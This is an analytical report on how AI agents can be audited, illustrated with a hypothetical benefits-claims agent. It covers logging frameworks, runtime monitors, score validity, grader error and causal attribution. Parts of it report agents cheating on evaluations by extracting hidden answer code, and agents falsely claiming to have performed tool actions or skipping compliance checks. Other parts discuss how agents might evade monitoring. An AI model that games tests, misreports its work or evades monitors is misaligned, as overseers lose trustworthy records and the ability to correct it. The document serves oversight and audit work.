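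Decision quality is harder to fit in. Solozobov distinguishes evidence that an organisation followed a process from evidence that the process was adequate to the risks. The claims agent could follow every rule and still refuse a claimant because her earnings record was three months out of date. The five-part verdict would be "comply" unless the office already had a rule about how recent records must be. Nian and colleagues could reply that the office should add such a rule, but that only helps with problems someone has anticipated.

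Solozobov judges that conventional rules engines can fill five of the six groups by design and that AI agents can fill none completely. These scores come from one independent researcher's analysis rather than tests of real systems, and they seem too pessimistic for the claims agent, whose rules tool is itself a conventional program. He fairly concedes that a trace alone cannot show whether a human reviewer's intervention was substantive or ceremonial.

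Neither scheme shows whether an intervention that nobody attempted would have worked. If no caseworker tried to stop the letter, even a perfect record of the run will not show whether a caseworker could have. The auditor would have to test that separately.

### The evidence for the framework

Nian and colleagues support their position with three studies of different tools, covering the periods before, during and after a run. They reason that before release, an inspector can examine code but not what the agent will do. During a run, software that intercepts actions can both control and record them. Afterwards, an investigator can use only the evidence that survived.

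To study the period before release, researchers used a program called Agent Audit to scan the code of six prominent open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. It produced 617 security findings and classified 269 of them as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the language model without validating it. The researchers argue that a system with unvalidated inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy records of its actions.

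That inference is plausible but indirect. The 617 findings don't measure auditability, and a project could have excellent logs or none at all whether or not its tools are secure. Only 134 of the findings were in the tool's highest tier of confidence. When a later version was run on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, the tool's own triage dismissed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives, mostly because they reflected deliberate design choices. The 617 findings are therefore better read as a list of places to check than as a count of defects.

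The study of running agents is more encouraging. Aegis, another of the group's tools, intercepts each tool call before it is executed. It extracts the text, checks it for signs of risk, applies the policies and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. It also writes a signed record of the call. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so a claimant would not notice the difference.

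This largely answers the objection that auditable agents would be too slow, but not the objection that they would cost too much, because the measurement leaves out storage, maintenance and the reviewer's time. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers selected, but it also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, the office's 10,000 tool calls would produce about 120 false alarms. Someone has to deal with each one, which will probably cost far more than the computing. Aegis is also better at recording the immediate executor of an action than the chain of delegation behind it.

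Implicit execution tracing is a method for cases in which the logs are missing. As each agent in a group writes, the method slightly biases its choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later analyse the finished text and estimate which agent wrote which part. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed about 82% to 87% of tokens (the small units of text that a model produces) to the right agent. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers in a harder test, agent-level attribution fell to between 21% and 24%, though the comparison methods reached no more than about 4%.

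This kind of recovery works only if the provider installs the signal before the run. It would also do little for the refused claimant. The auditor needs to know which file the agent opened, and already knows which agent wrote the letter because the office uses only one. The method cannot recover a field that nobody captured, check a policy or repair an altered record. The tests did not include an attacker trying to destroy the signal.

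Together, the studies make a reasonable case that providers could keep much better records than they do. The researchers acknowledge that the studies don't include a complete audit of a deployed system, from raw evidence to verdict. They also built all three tools themselves and tested no commercial agents. An independent audit of a real agent with known violations would provide much stronger evidence for the framework.

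### What monitoring tools record

Monitoring tells the people who run a system whether the agent is up, how much it costs and whether anything looks unusual. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of monitoring tools, finds that most collect metrics, logs and traces, and add functions such as evaluation and prompt optimisation. Its sample log shows a planning agent dividing a refund request into a policy check, a call to the refund service and a verification.

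*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that engineers typically log every model call, tool call, use of memory and decision branch, along with totals such as error rates and response times. Nian and colleagues find that retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers between agents are often missing from the logs. Both may be right, because engineers have most reason to log what helps them fix faults, and less reason to log an approval that went smoothly.

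Some platforms fall well short of either description. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that developers on Agentverse, a service that hosts agents, can see only a rolling window of recent log entries. The platform has no searchable history, no tracing of execution paths and no alerts for unexpected behaviour, although separate products such as LangSmith and Langfuse offer tracing. To meet the EU's six-month minimum, an office using such a platform would have to copy its logs elsewhere before they disappeared.

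Closed models create another gap. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) argues that rigorous audit logging is infeasible for outsiders who can see only a system's inputs and outputs, and calls on cloud companies to provide controlled access to more information. This is true of faults inside the model, but a provider can still log everything its harness sends to a closed model and everything the model returns, which would be enough to show that the agent had used the wrong claimant's file.

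Monitoring and audit also require different kinds of answer. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes rules that consider the agent's identity, its steps so far, its proposed action and the state of the organisation, and return a probability that the action would violate a policy. This improves on a fixed permission to send letters, which ignores everything that happened earlier in the run. A 30% chance of a violation may be an excellent reason to hold a letter for review, but a claimant who asks whether the office broke its own rules needs a definite answer.

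Researchers have started to treat the adequacy of logs as a problem in itself. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists among the field's open challenges whether the evidence is sufficient and whether conclusions drawn from logs are valid.

### What governance staff say they lack

Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten practitioners and experts in AI governance and surveyed 370 executives involved in it. The interviewees' most basic complaint was that companies do not know which agents they have. Employees can now create agents with little or no programming, and some companies have thousands. Nearly all interviewees wanted an inventory showing what each agent is, who owns it and whether it is active.

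The interviewees also worried about permissions. An agent often runs with the access rights of the person who created it, so a colleague without access to health records may be able to get them by asking the agent. An ordinary log of inputs and outputs would show the answer the colleague got but not the permissions that made it possible. They therefore wanted records of the active permissions and the context of each decision, and maps of how agents and tools connect. They also wanted a way to stop an agent, and one asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?"

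In the survey, 80.2% of executives rated automatic safeguards that block policy violations as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. These figures measure what executives consider important, not what their companies have. The authors work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance products, and ten interviews cannot show how common any problem is. Still, the complaints are specific, and several closely match missing fields in Nian and colleagues' framework.

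The interviewees asked for traces of the agent's reasoning, which they valued as a "gold-mine" for finding faults. The traces can suggest where to look, but they may not be true, so an auditor should give more weight to the tool calls and their results.

For NIST's March 2026 report, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in spring 2025 with federal agencies, companies, academics and civil society, and reviewed 87 papers. Participants complained that they had no trusted standards for monitoring, that it was often unclear what to measure, and that they didn't know what to do with an anomaly once they found it. Logs were fragmented across distributed systems. The claims agent's records are split between companies, so an auditor might find no shared identifier to link the parts of one run.

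Few of the workshop comments concerned compliance monitoring, but one participant asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" That question raises the issue of auditor independence. The report also lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing as an open question. The two are hard to separate partly because NIST defines monitoring so broadly that it would include most of an auditor's work.

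The NIST report catalogues what people said and wrote but does not measure how often each problem occurs. Its literature review stopped in June 2025, so some of the tools will have improved since.

### Cost and privacy

Workshop participants repeatedly mentioned cost, particularly for agents that work on long tasks and for any arrangement that requires human review. Some thought organisations would avoid monitoring unless it became cheaper. A small benefits office could reasonably ask why it should pay to record thousands of correct decisions to explain a few wrong ones.

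Proposition 1 suggests that the office can limit the expense by identifying the rules it has to prove it followed and recording the fields needed to decide each one. Nian and colleagues recommend this selective recording. But a future complaint may involve a rule that nobody had in mind, and a field that wasn't recorded will then be unrecoverable. The office should therefore be generous with fields that take little storage, such as version numbers and times, and more selective with full documents.

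Privacy is the harder objection, because a complete trace of a benefits claim may contain earnings, illnesses and family circumstances, and copying it into a log gives more people access to it. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that organisations cannot legally share without consent. Data protection law also requires organisations to collect no more than they need.

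Redaction can help, but it can also leave the auditor unable to tell whether a rule was followed. If the office removes the claimant's identity from every log entry, she can no longer see that the agent opened the wrong person's file. A coded identifier would be better, because she could check that the code on the claim matches the code on the file without learning either person's name. Nian and colleagues mention redaction, encryption and restricted access as possible solutions, but acknowledge that they have not established which would preserve enough detail for an audit.

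### What supervisors need from monitoring

Reed and colleagues write that a regulator needs to understand how an AI system might act, so that it can judge before the system goes into service whether the organisation has guarded against the risks. It also needs to understand why a failure happened, so that it can judge whether the proposed remedy will prevent another. In the benefits office, the regulator would ask beforehand whether the agent could confuse two people with the same name. After the wrongful refusal, it would ask whether a new identity check would have caught the mistake.

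They argue that AI agents make both tasks difficult because their responses are unpredictable and hard to reproduce. They add that a single breach reveals little about whether the same service, or a similar one, will repeat it. They say that the obvious solution, monitoring the agent and installing guardrails that block unwanted actions, is "also challenged" by autonomy, because training that rewards an agent for reaching its goal may encourage it to get round the monitoring.

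The same paper later recommends more monitoring, so it does not claim that monitoring cannot work. It calls for real-time access to logs and test results, clear routes for escalating problems and possibly the authority to suspend a system, and predicts that automated supervisory systems will do most of this work. It mainly criticizes supervision that relies on reports written after the event.

Their point about individual breaches is also weaker than it looks. A supervisor can learn little about the next claim from one wrong-file error, but even random errors have a frequency that the supervisor can measure over many claims. If the agent opens the wrong file in 30 of 1,000 claims, and 28 of those claimants share a name with someone else, the supervisor has found a pattern. The Mills Review, a 2026 report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority that Reed and colleagues quote, similarly says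 that records of what agents did, and on what authority, would help to resolve individual complaints and, in aggregate, to detect systemic patterns.

The risk that an agent will evade monitoring depends partly on where the monitor is. If the office relies on the agent's own summary of a run, the agent can leave things out. It has less opportunity to do so if every letter must pass through a harness that writes its own log, as Aegis does. An agent that finds another route to the mail system could still escape notice, so the auditor should compare the log with the letters that went out.

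Monitoring is least useful for foresight. Before an agent has done any work, monitoring gives a supervisor no evidence of what it will do, and even a long record of good behaviour may not show how the agent will handle next year's change in the benefit rules. Tests before release and a limited pilot have to fill some of that gap. Monitoring can be much more useful for diagnosis, provided that someone has chosen which fields to record with an investigation in mind.

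The office may not want to choose these fields. Reed and colleagues observe that detailed monitoring produces evidence that regulators can use against the organisation that collected it, while minimal monitoring allows the organisation to claim ignorance. If the office leaves out the approval field, it cannot prove that its caseworkers approved the refusals, but nobody else can easily prove that they did not. Regulators therefore have good reason to specify the fields themselves and to treat an undecidable result as a failure of the office's duty to keep records.

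*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that policymakers and standards bodies define "audit profiles", each setting out the minimum evidence for a sector. A profile for benefits decisions could be fairly short. It might require coded identifiers for the claimant and every file retrieved, the values sent to and returned by the rules tool, the versions of the model, harness and rules, the approving caseworker's name and the time of approval, and the final letter.

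## What a score must carry before an auditor can rely on it

No director has time to read thousands of traces, so the benefits office summarises them in a compliance score. Before relying on the score, an auditor needs to know what it measures, whether a second measurement would give a similar result, how far chance could have moved it, and which runs it covers. She also needs to know whether the harness and the grader (the person or program that marks each run) stayed the same. Without this information, she cannot tell whether the fall from 94% to 90% has anything to do with the agent.

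### What "compliance" measures

A score has construct validity if it measures what it is named after. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on tests for language models, a high score on a test of "intelligence" may be irrelevant or even misleading if the test has low construct validity.

The compliance score could easily have this problem. Suppose the grader passes a run whenever the letter matches the result from the rules tool. A run in which the agent opened the wrong person's file would pass, because the letter would correctly report a calculation based on somebody else's earnings. The office would be measuring whether the letter matches the tool's result, which is worth knowing but isn't compliance with the benefit rules.

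The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises outside evaluators to write down, before they test, why they are testing, exactly what they are measuring and what they are leaving out. It also advises them to measure the components separately. The benefits office would need a list of the rules that its score covers, with separate figures for identity checks, income calculations and approvals.

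A test can also measure the right thing but contain faulty tasks or grading. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, or that more capable agents failed more often, and used the patterns to write a marking guide. Language models then reviewed the logs, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

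When they excluded these tasks, the average chance that an agent would succeed five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Removing tasks that almost every agent fails will raise the average whether or not the tasks contain errors, but an earlier study had already found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks. Similarly, if every version of the claims agent fails the same invented claim, an auditor should check the answer key for errors, such as using last year's income limit.

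Even a correct test may not predict how an agent will behave once it is deployed. In 13 of the sound airline tasks, the simulated customer pushed the agent to break the company's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. Claimants also argue, so a provider that tests its agent only with cooperative claimants may overestimate how well the agent will follow the rules.

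### Whether the agent repeats itself

A measurement is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives about the same result. With agents, much of the variation comes from the agent itself. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure this variation in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run the agent several times on each task and calculate p, the share of runs that succeed. The task's consistency is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They then average the consistency over all the tasks.

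Two agents with the same 90% score can differ greatly on this measure. The first handles nine claims in ten correctly every time and always fails on the tenth, so its consistency is 1. The second has a 90% chance of success on every claim, so its consistency is 0.8², or 0.64. The office could find out which claims the first agent fails on and send them to a caseworker. It could not do this with the second, which might fail on any claim.

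Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks, running each task five times. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only slightly. Most models still performed well when the researchers made tools fail, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. A provider that rewords its harness could therefore change the compliance score by accident. The researchers used only one harness for each benchmark, so other harnesses might give different results.

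### How much of the fall could be chance

Suppose each of the two figures comes from one week's sample of 200 runs. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between two such samples would vary by chance, is:

√(0.94 × 0.06 / 200 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 200) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the office repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. For a measured fall of four points, the interval runs from a rise of about one point to a fall of about nine. The agent may have improved slightly, or it may have declined by more than twice as much as the dashboard shows.

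With 2,000 runs a week, the interval extends from about 2 to 6 points, and chance becomes a poor explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 94% to 90%, the office would need about 720 runs in each sample. A small office might have to combine several weeks of claims to get that many.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If the 200 runs are 50 test claims processed four times each, and the agent always handles a given claim the same way, the repeats add no information about other claims. With a new set of 50 claims each month, the interval would then run from about −7 to 15 points.

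NIST addressed this problem in AI 800-3, published in February 2026. The accompanying announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the particular questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In the benefits office, the auditor needs benchmark accuracy to know how the agent did on the 50 test claims, and generalized accuracy to predict how it will treat next month's claimants.

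NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. These models separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. They often give narrower intervals, but they require more assumptions about the data.

### Easy claims and hard claims

Even if chance doesn't explain the lower score in April, the office's agent may not have changed since March. If the agent complies in 96% of easy claims and 80% of hard ones, its score would fall if a larger share of April's claims were hard.

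| | Share of claims that are easy | Compliance on easy claims | Compliance on hard claims | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 87.5% | 96% | 80% | 94% |
| April | 62.5% | 96% | 80% | 90% |

The whole fall comes from the change in the mix of claims. An auditor can check for this by calculating what April's score would have been with March's mix. Here it would have been 94%, which is no lower than March's score.

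A change in the mix of claims can also hide a real decline. If the office had 62.5% easy claims in March and 87.5% in April, and the agent became four points worse on both kinds, the overall score would be 90% in both months, and the director would have no reason to call the auditor.

This adjustment needs more data than the headline score. A March sample of 200 runs would contain only 25 hard claims, so the 80% figure for hard claims would have an interval from about 64% to 96%. The office must also classify claims by facts known before the run, such as the number of employers. If staff label a claim "hard" because the agent failed on it, the comparison is circular. Intuition may not help much either, since NIST found that the difficulty ratings question writers assigned on one benchmark were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for 22 language models.

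*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reports that agent rankings and deployment decisions vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the grader. The office should therefore publish the dates its score covers, how it chose the runs, the mix of claims and any runs it left out. For example, leaving out runs that timed out would inflate the score of an agent that tends to get stuck on complicated claims.

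### The same model in two harnesses

A change of harness can move a score by much more than four points. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The higher one comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available. Both scores are the best from several reasoning-effort settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still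 scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9%, a Provider Adapter result, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a Standard result. TNW admits that its own coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

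OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI obviously prefers the higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support its explanation.

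The benefits office needs a score from the harness it will use. If that harness discards the claimant's earlier correspondence halfway through a long case, a score from a harness with better memory is weak evidence of how the agent will handle such cases. The better-performing harness can also be harder to audit. ARC Prize notes that it cannot see the reasoning the Provider Adapter preserves, whereas the notes in the Standard harness are visible.

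### Broken tests and cheating

SWE-Bench Pro tests whether agents can make changes to real software projects, and grades each solution with hidden tests. On the 731 public tasks, the pass rate of the leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken.

OpenAI began with an automated filter, which flagged 286 tasks. Software agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement on each. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed every flagged task. The first review identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers identified 249 (34.1%). Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so neither would have caught a fault that the filter missed.

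The faults push scores in both directions, so nobody can correct the published scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Some hidden tests required details missing from the instructions and so rejected working solutions. Other tests checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. Some instructions were incomplete or misleading. If every broken task had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%. The best model scored well above that, so it must have passed many of the broken tasks. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

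Even if every task is sound, evaluators have to decide how to score an agent that cheats. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, faced this decision with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

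METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The model and its behaviour are the same in every row. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

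If the grader checks whether a field says "approved", the claims agent could cheat in a more mundane way by filling in the field itself. The office should decide how to count such runs before it sees the results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose the treatment that gives the better score. It should also report the number of these runs separately.

### When a language model does the grading

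Checking some rules, such as a requirement to explain decisions clearly, requires judgement, and caseworkers don't have time to read every letter. Many evaluators therefore use a second language model to grade the agent's work. It receives the trace, the final result and a rubric (a written set of marking criteria), and returns a mark, usually with reasons.

The grader makes mistakes, and these can change the score. Suppose the agent complies in 94% of runs in both March and April. In March, the grader wrongly fails 1% of the compliant runs and catches 80% of the violations, so the reported score is about 94%. In April, the office switches to a stricter grader that wrongly fails 5% of the compliant runs but catches 90% of the violations. The reported score falls to about 90%, although the agent hasn't changed.

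The April grader finds more of the real violations, but almost half of the violations it reports are false. The office will discover this only if people check the grader's work. The International Network advises evaluators to compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample. Kirgis and colleagues add that the sample should include runs from each category, preferably ones that evaluators did not use to refine the rubric. If caseworkers check only the runs that the grader marked as failures, they will not find the violations it missed.

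Language models used as graders can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own output, according to earlier research cited in *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026). A second grader is a weak safeguard if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

Bousetouane's most useful contribution is to separate findings that anyone can verify in the trace from a grader's opinions. In tests covering 23,500 agent turns in finance, healthcare and programming, some agents claimed to have logged or updated information without calling the necessary tool. Others skipped required compliance checks. A grader that read only the final answer could miss both failures, but a simple program can check whether a tool call appears in the trace. Independent replication would be valuable because Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, whose software ran the tests. The distinction between verifiable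 findings and opinions does not depend on his results, however.

For the benefits office, a grade of "clarity: 3 out of 5" gives an auditor almost nothing to check. It would be more useful to record that the run broke the approval rule because the agent sent a refusal at step 9 and the trace contains no earlier approval. The auditor can then look up step 9 and decide for herself. Where the criterion is a matter of judgement, the grader can at least quote the sentence it found unclear. Kirgis and colleagues recommend storing the grader's input, rubric and decision in the log so that someone can regrade the run later.

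They also consider the objection that using one language model to grade another only shifts the reliability problem to the grader. They reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished trace is far easier than completing a long task, so a model that makes a poor agent may still be a competent grader. This is plausible for spotting a missing approval, but less convincing for deciding whether the agent should have asked the claimant for another payslip, because the grader then needs much the same judgement as the agent.

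### Telling the possible causes apart

To explain why the score fell, the auditor needs records that distinguish a change in the agent from a change in the claims or the marking.

| What may have changed | What the office should record | How the auditor can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, the company serving it, and settings such as reasoning effort | Run both versions on the same claims in the same harness |
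| Harness | Code version, instructions, tools, memory settings and time limits | Run both versions with the same model |
| Grader | Version, rubric, and the input and decision for each run | Mark the March traces again with the April grader |
| Case mix | Facts about each claim known before the run, sampling method and exclusions | Recalculate April's score with March's mix |

The auditor should normally start with the last two tests, which take little extra work because they use runs the office already has. For the other two, she needs a fixed set of claims and a copy of the March agent. She can't run that agent if the model's developer has withdrawn the old version, so the office should run the old and new versions side by side before each switch and keep the results. It should also freeze the records and rules the agent uses in these tests, since an updated income limit could also change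 the results.

A version name isn't always enough to identify a model. The International Network warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities depending on which company serves it, and that a company may change its serving configuration in ways that are hard to detect from overall results. Running a small set of test claims every week would give the office a chance of noticing such a change.

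The effects of the causes may not simply add together either. Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of harnesses changed with the model, so a new model might lower the score by one point in the old harness and by four in the new one. In that case, the auditor should report the results for each combination, because no single number describes the model's effect. These comparisons explain only why the average score changed, not why the agent refused a particular claimant.

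### Current guidance from NIST

NIST's main guidance on running these tests is AI 800-2, which it released as a draft in January 2026. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST describes the draft as preliminary and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run tests, and analyze and report results. It is voluntary, and NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

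The International Network's guide, published in July, builds on this draft and still linked to the initial version. It tells evaluators to report confidence intervals or similar measures of uncertainty, keep full logs, and record the model version, code version and settings. The guide mostly covers testing models. For the extra problems of testing agents, it refers readers to other sources, including the NIST draft and Rabanser and colleagues. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility. That code might help with the model inside the claims agent, but it was not written for the benefits office's own score.

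In August, NIST (2026) introduced the TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems, including agents. This is closer to what a benefits office needs than a benchmark is, because claimants care about whether they receive the right money. According to NIST's statistical guidance, no single formula for measuring performance suits every evaluation. The office and its regulator will still have to agree on how many runs to sample and what score is acceptable.

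### Decisions that an imperfect score can support

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good argument for regulators to keep using scores, even though scores can mislead in many ways. METR had no robust estimate of the model's time horizon, but it still had to judge whether the model could fully automate AI research. It concluded that the model could not, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence was enough because METR only needed to place the model below a threshold.

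A score of 90% from 200 runs has an interval from about 86% to 94%. If the benefits office has promised to suspend the agent when compliance falls below 80%, this score is good enough to keep it running, provided that the score measures the right thing and the grader is reasonably accurate. But the score cannot show whether the provider has broken a contract that guarantees 92%, because 92% is inside the interval.

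Scores also help an auditor decide where to look. The International Network says that automated evaluations can be particularly valuable as a screening tool alongside periodic human review. If compliance drops on claims from self-employed people, the auditor can read those traces first, and a false alarm will take her a few hours to check. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators searching for rare, serious incidents to worry most about missing one, because people can easily check the few that turn up. One verified case of the agent sending a refusal without approval proves that the agent can do this, whatever its overall score.

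A good score is much weaker evidence that something cannot happen. If the auditor finds no unapproved refusals in 200 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 150 in 10,000 claims. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare but catastrophic failures.

They also argue that the standard should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts on its own. With such a score, the office could reasonably let the agent draft letters for caseworkers to check, then use their corrections to measure how accurate the score is. It should demand much better evidence before letting the agent send refusals by itself.

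A regulator that wants to impose a fine should rely on verified violations, since a four-point fall in the score could come from a change in the grader or the mix of claims. It can act on weaker evidence when it asks for more records or orders a short suspension, because it can reverse either decision if the agent turns out to be sound. But during a suspension, claimants may have to wait longer for their money while caseworkers do the agent's work.

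## What it takes to show what caused an agent's decision

When the refused claimant writes to ask why, a caseworker could answer from the trace, which shows that the agent opened an earnings file, sent the figures to the rules tool, received "not entitled" and wrote the letter. The caseworker could also ask the agent, which would produce a fluent paragraph about earnings above the limit. The trace records what happened and the paragraph is the model's explanation of it, but neither establishes what caused the refusal. A causal claim is about what would have happened if a step had gone differently, for example that the agent would have awarded the benefit if it had opened the right file.

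The run with the right file is a counterfactual. It never took place, so no trace contains it. To get evidence about it, someone has to intervene by changing one step, leaving everything before it the same and observing what follows. The office could restore a copy of its system to the moment before the retrieval, give the agent the right file and let it finish the claim.

People who investigate agent failures often skip this and instead read the finished trace, or have a language model read it, and label the step that seems responsible. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that a reader of a finished trace cannot tell a cause from something that accompanied the failure. Tests of this kind of reading can also overstate how well it works. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, cite a finding that always blaming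 the last step agrees with the official answer 67% to 96% of the time on existing test sets. Blaming the last step would give the wrong answer in the wrong-file case, because the claims agent's last step is writing the letter and the mistake happened well before that.

### Four steps and three measures

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, a single-author draft from September, works through an artificial agent whose causes are known in advance, so that anyone can check a method against the right answer. Recast as the claims agent, it has four steps:

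1. The agent chooses one of two greetings for the letter. This has no effect on the decision.
2. It retrieves one of two earnings files, with equal probability. One is the claimant's, and the other belongs to someone with the same name who earns too much to qualify.
3. It chooses one of two labels for the office's filing system. This has no effect either.
4. It calls the rules tool. In 90% of runs it sends the earnings from the file it retrieved, and in 10% it mixes the two people up and sends the other one's earnings.

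The outcome is a number from 0 (award) to 1 (refusal). Half of it depends on the file and half on the tool call:

outcome = 0.5 × file + 0.5 × tool call

"File" is 1 if the agent retrieved the wrong file, "tool call" is 1 if it sent the wrong person's earnings, and "outcome" is 1 if it refused the claim. In the audited run, "file" and "tool call" are both 1, so "outcome" is 1.

To measure a step's effect, the auditor has the agent make that choice again from the same position, many times, and averages the outcomes. The effect is this average minus the original outcome, so a negative number means that redrawing the step made a refusal less likely. Mahale compares three versions, which differ in how they treat the later steps:

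- The total effect with fresh randomness lets every later step choose again with new random draws.
- The total effect with the original randomness lets the later steps respond, but gives each one the same random draw it had in the original run. A later step then changes only if the redrawn step gives it a reason to.
- The direct effect holds every later action at what the agent originally did, so the redrawn step can affect the outcome only by itself.

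| Step | Role | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, original randomness | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Inert | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | Decisive | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Filing label | Inert | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Rules tool call | Executing | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh randomness, the greeting looks exactly as important as the retrieval. When the agent redraws the greeting, it also retrieves a file again and gets the right one only half the time. The average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5, and this drop is counted as the greeting's effect. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every run of this agent, so more simulations would not separate them.

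Reusing the original draws solves this. A new greeting leads to the same wrong file and the same refusal, so the greeting's effect is 0. When the agent redraws the retrieval, it gets the right file half the time, the tool call follows, and the outcome in those runs is 0. The average is again 0.5, but this method attributes the effect only to the retrieval.

The direct effect of the retrieval is smaller because it is calculated with the tool still receiving the wrong earnings, even when the agent has the right file. The average outcome is then 0.75, which gives a direct effect of −0.25. The other −0.25 is the mediated effect, the part of the retrieval's influence that passes through the tool call. This split depends on a scenario in which the agent has the right file but sends the wrong person's earnings anyway, which it would do only one time in ten. Mahale recommends reporting how plausible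 the scenario is and treating the mediated effect as a rough bound when the scenario is unlikely.

### Why a zero does not clear a step

A step can contribute to the outcome even if its effect in the table is 0. Suppose the original run was one of the 10% in which the agent mixes up the two people. It retrieves the wrong file but sends the right earnings, so the outcome is 0.5. If the auditor redraws the retrieval and keeps the same random draw for the tool call, the agent may get the right file but then send the wrong earnings, and the outcome is again 0.5.

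The retrieval's total effect is therefore exactly 0, although it changed both halves of the result. Its direct effect on such runs has a magnitude of 0.25. Repeating the experiment won't help because the two influences cancel, and the measure with fresh randomness is also 0 on these runs.

The cancellation is exact only because the file and the tool call have equal weight. Mahale tried five other weightings, and none produced an exact zero. A real agent would rarely be so evenly balanced, but a partial cancellation could still make a decisive step look minor.

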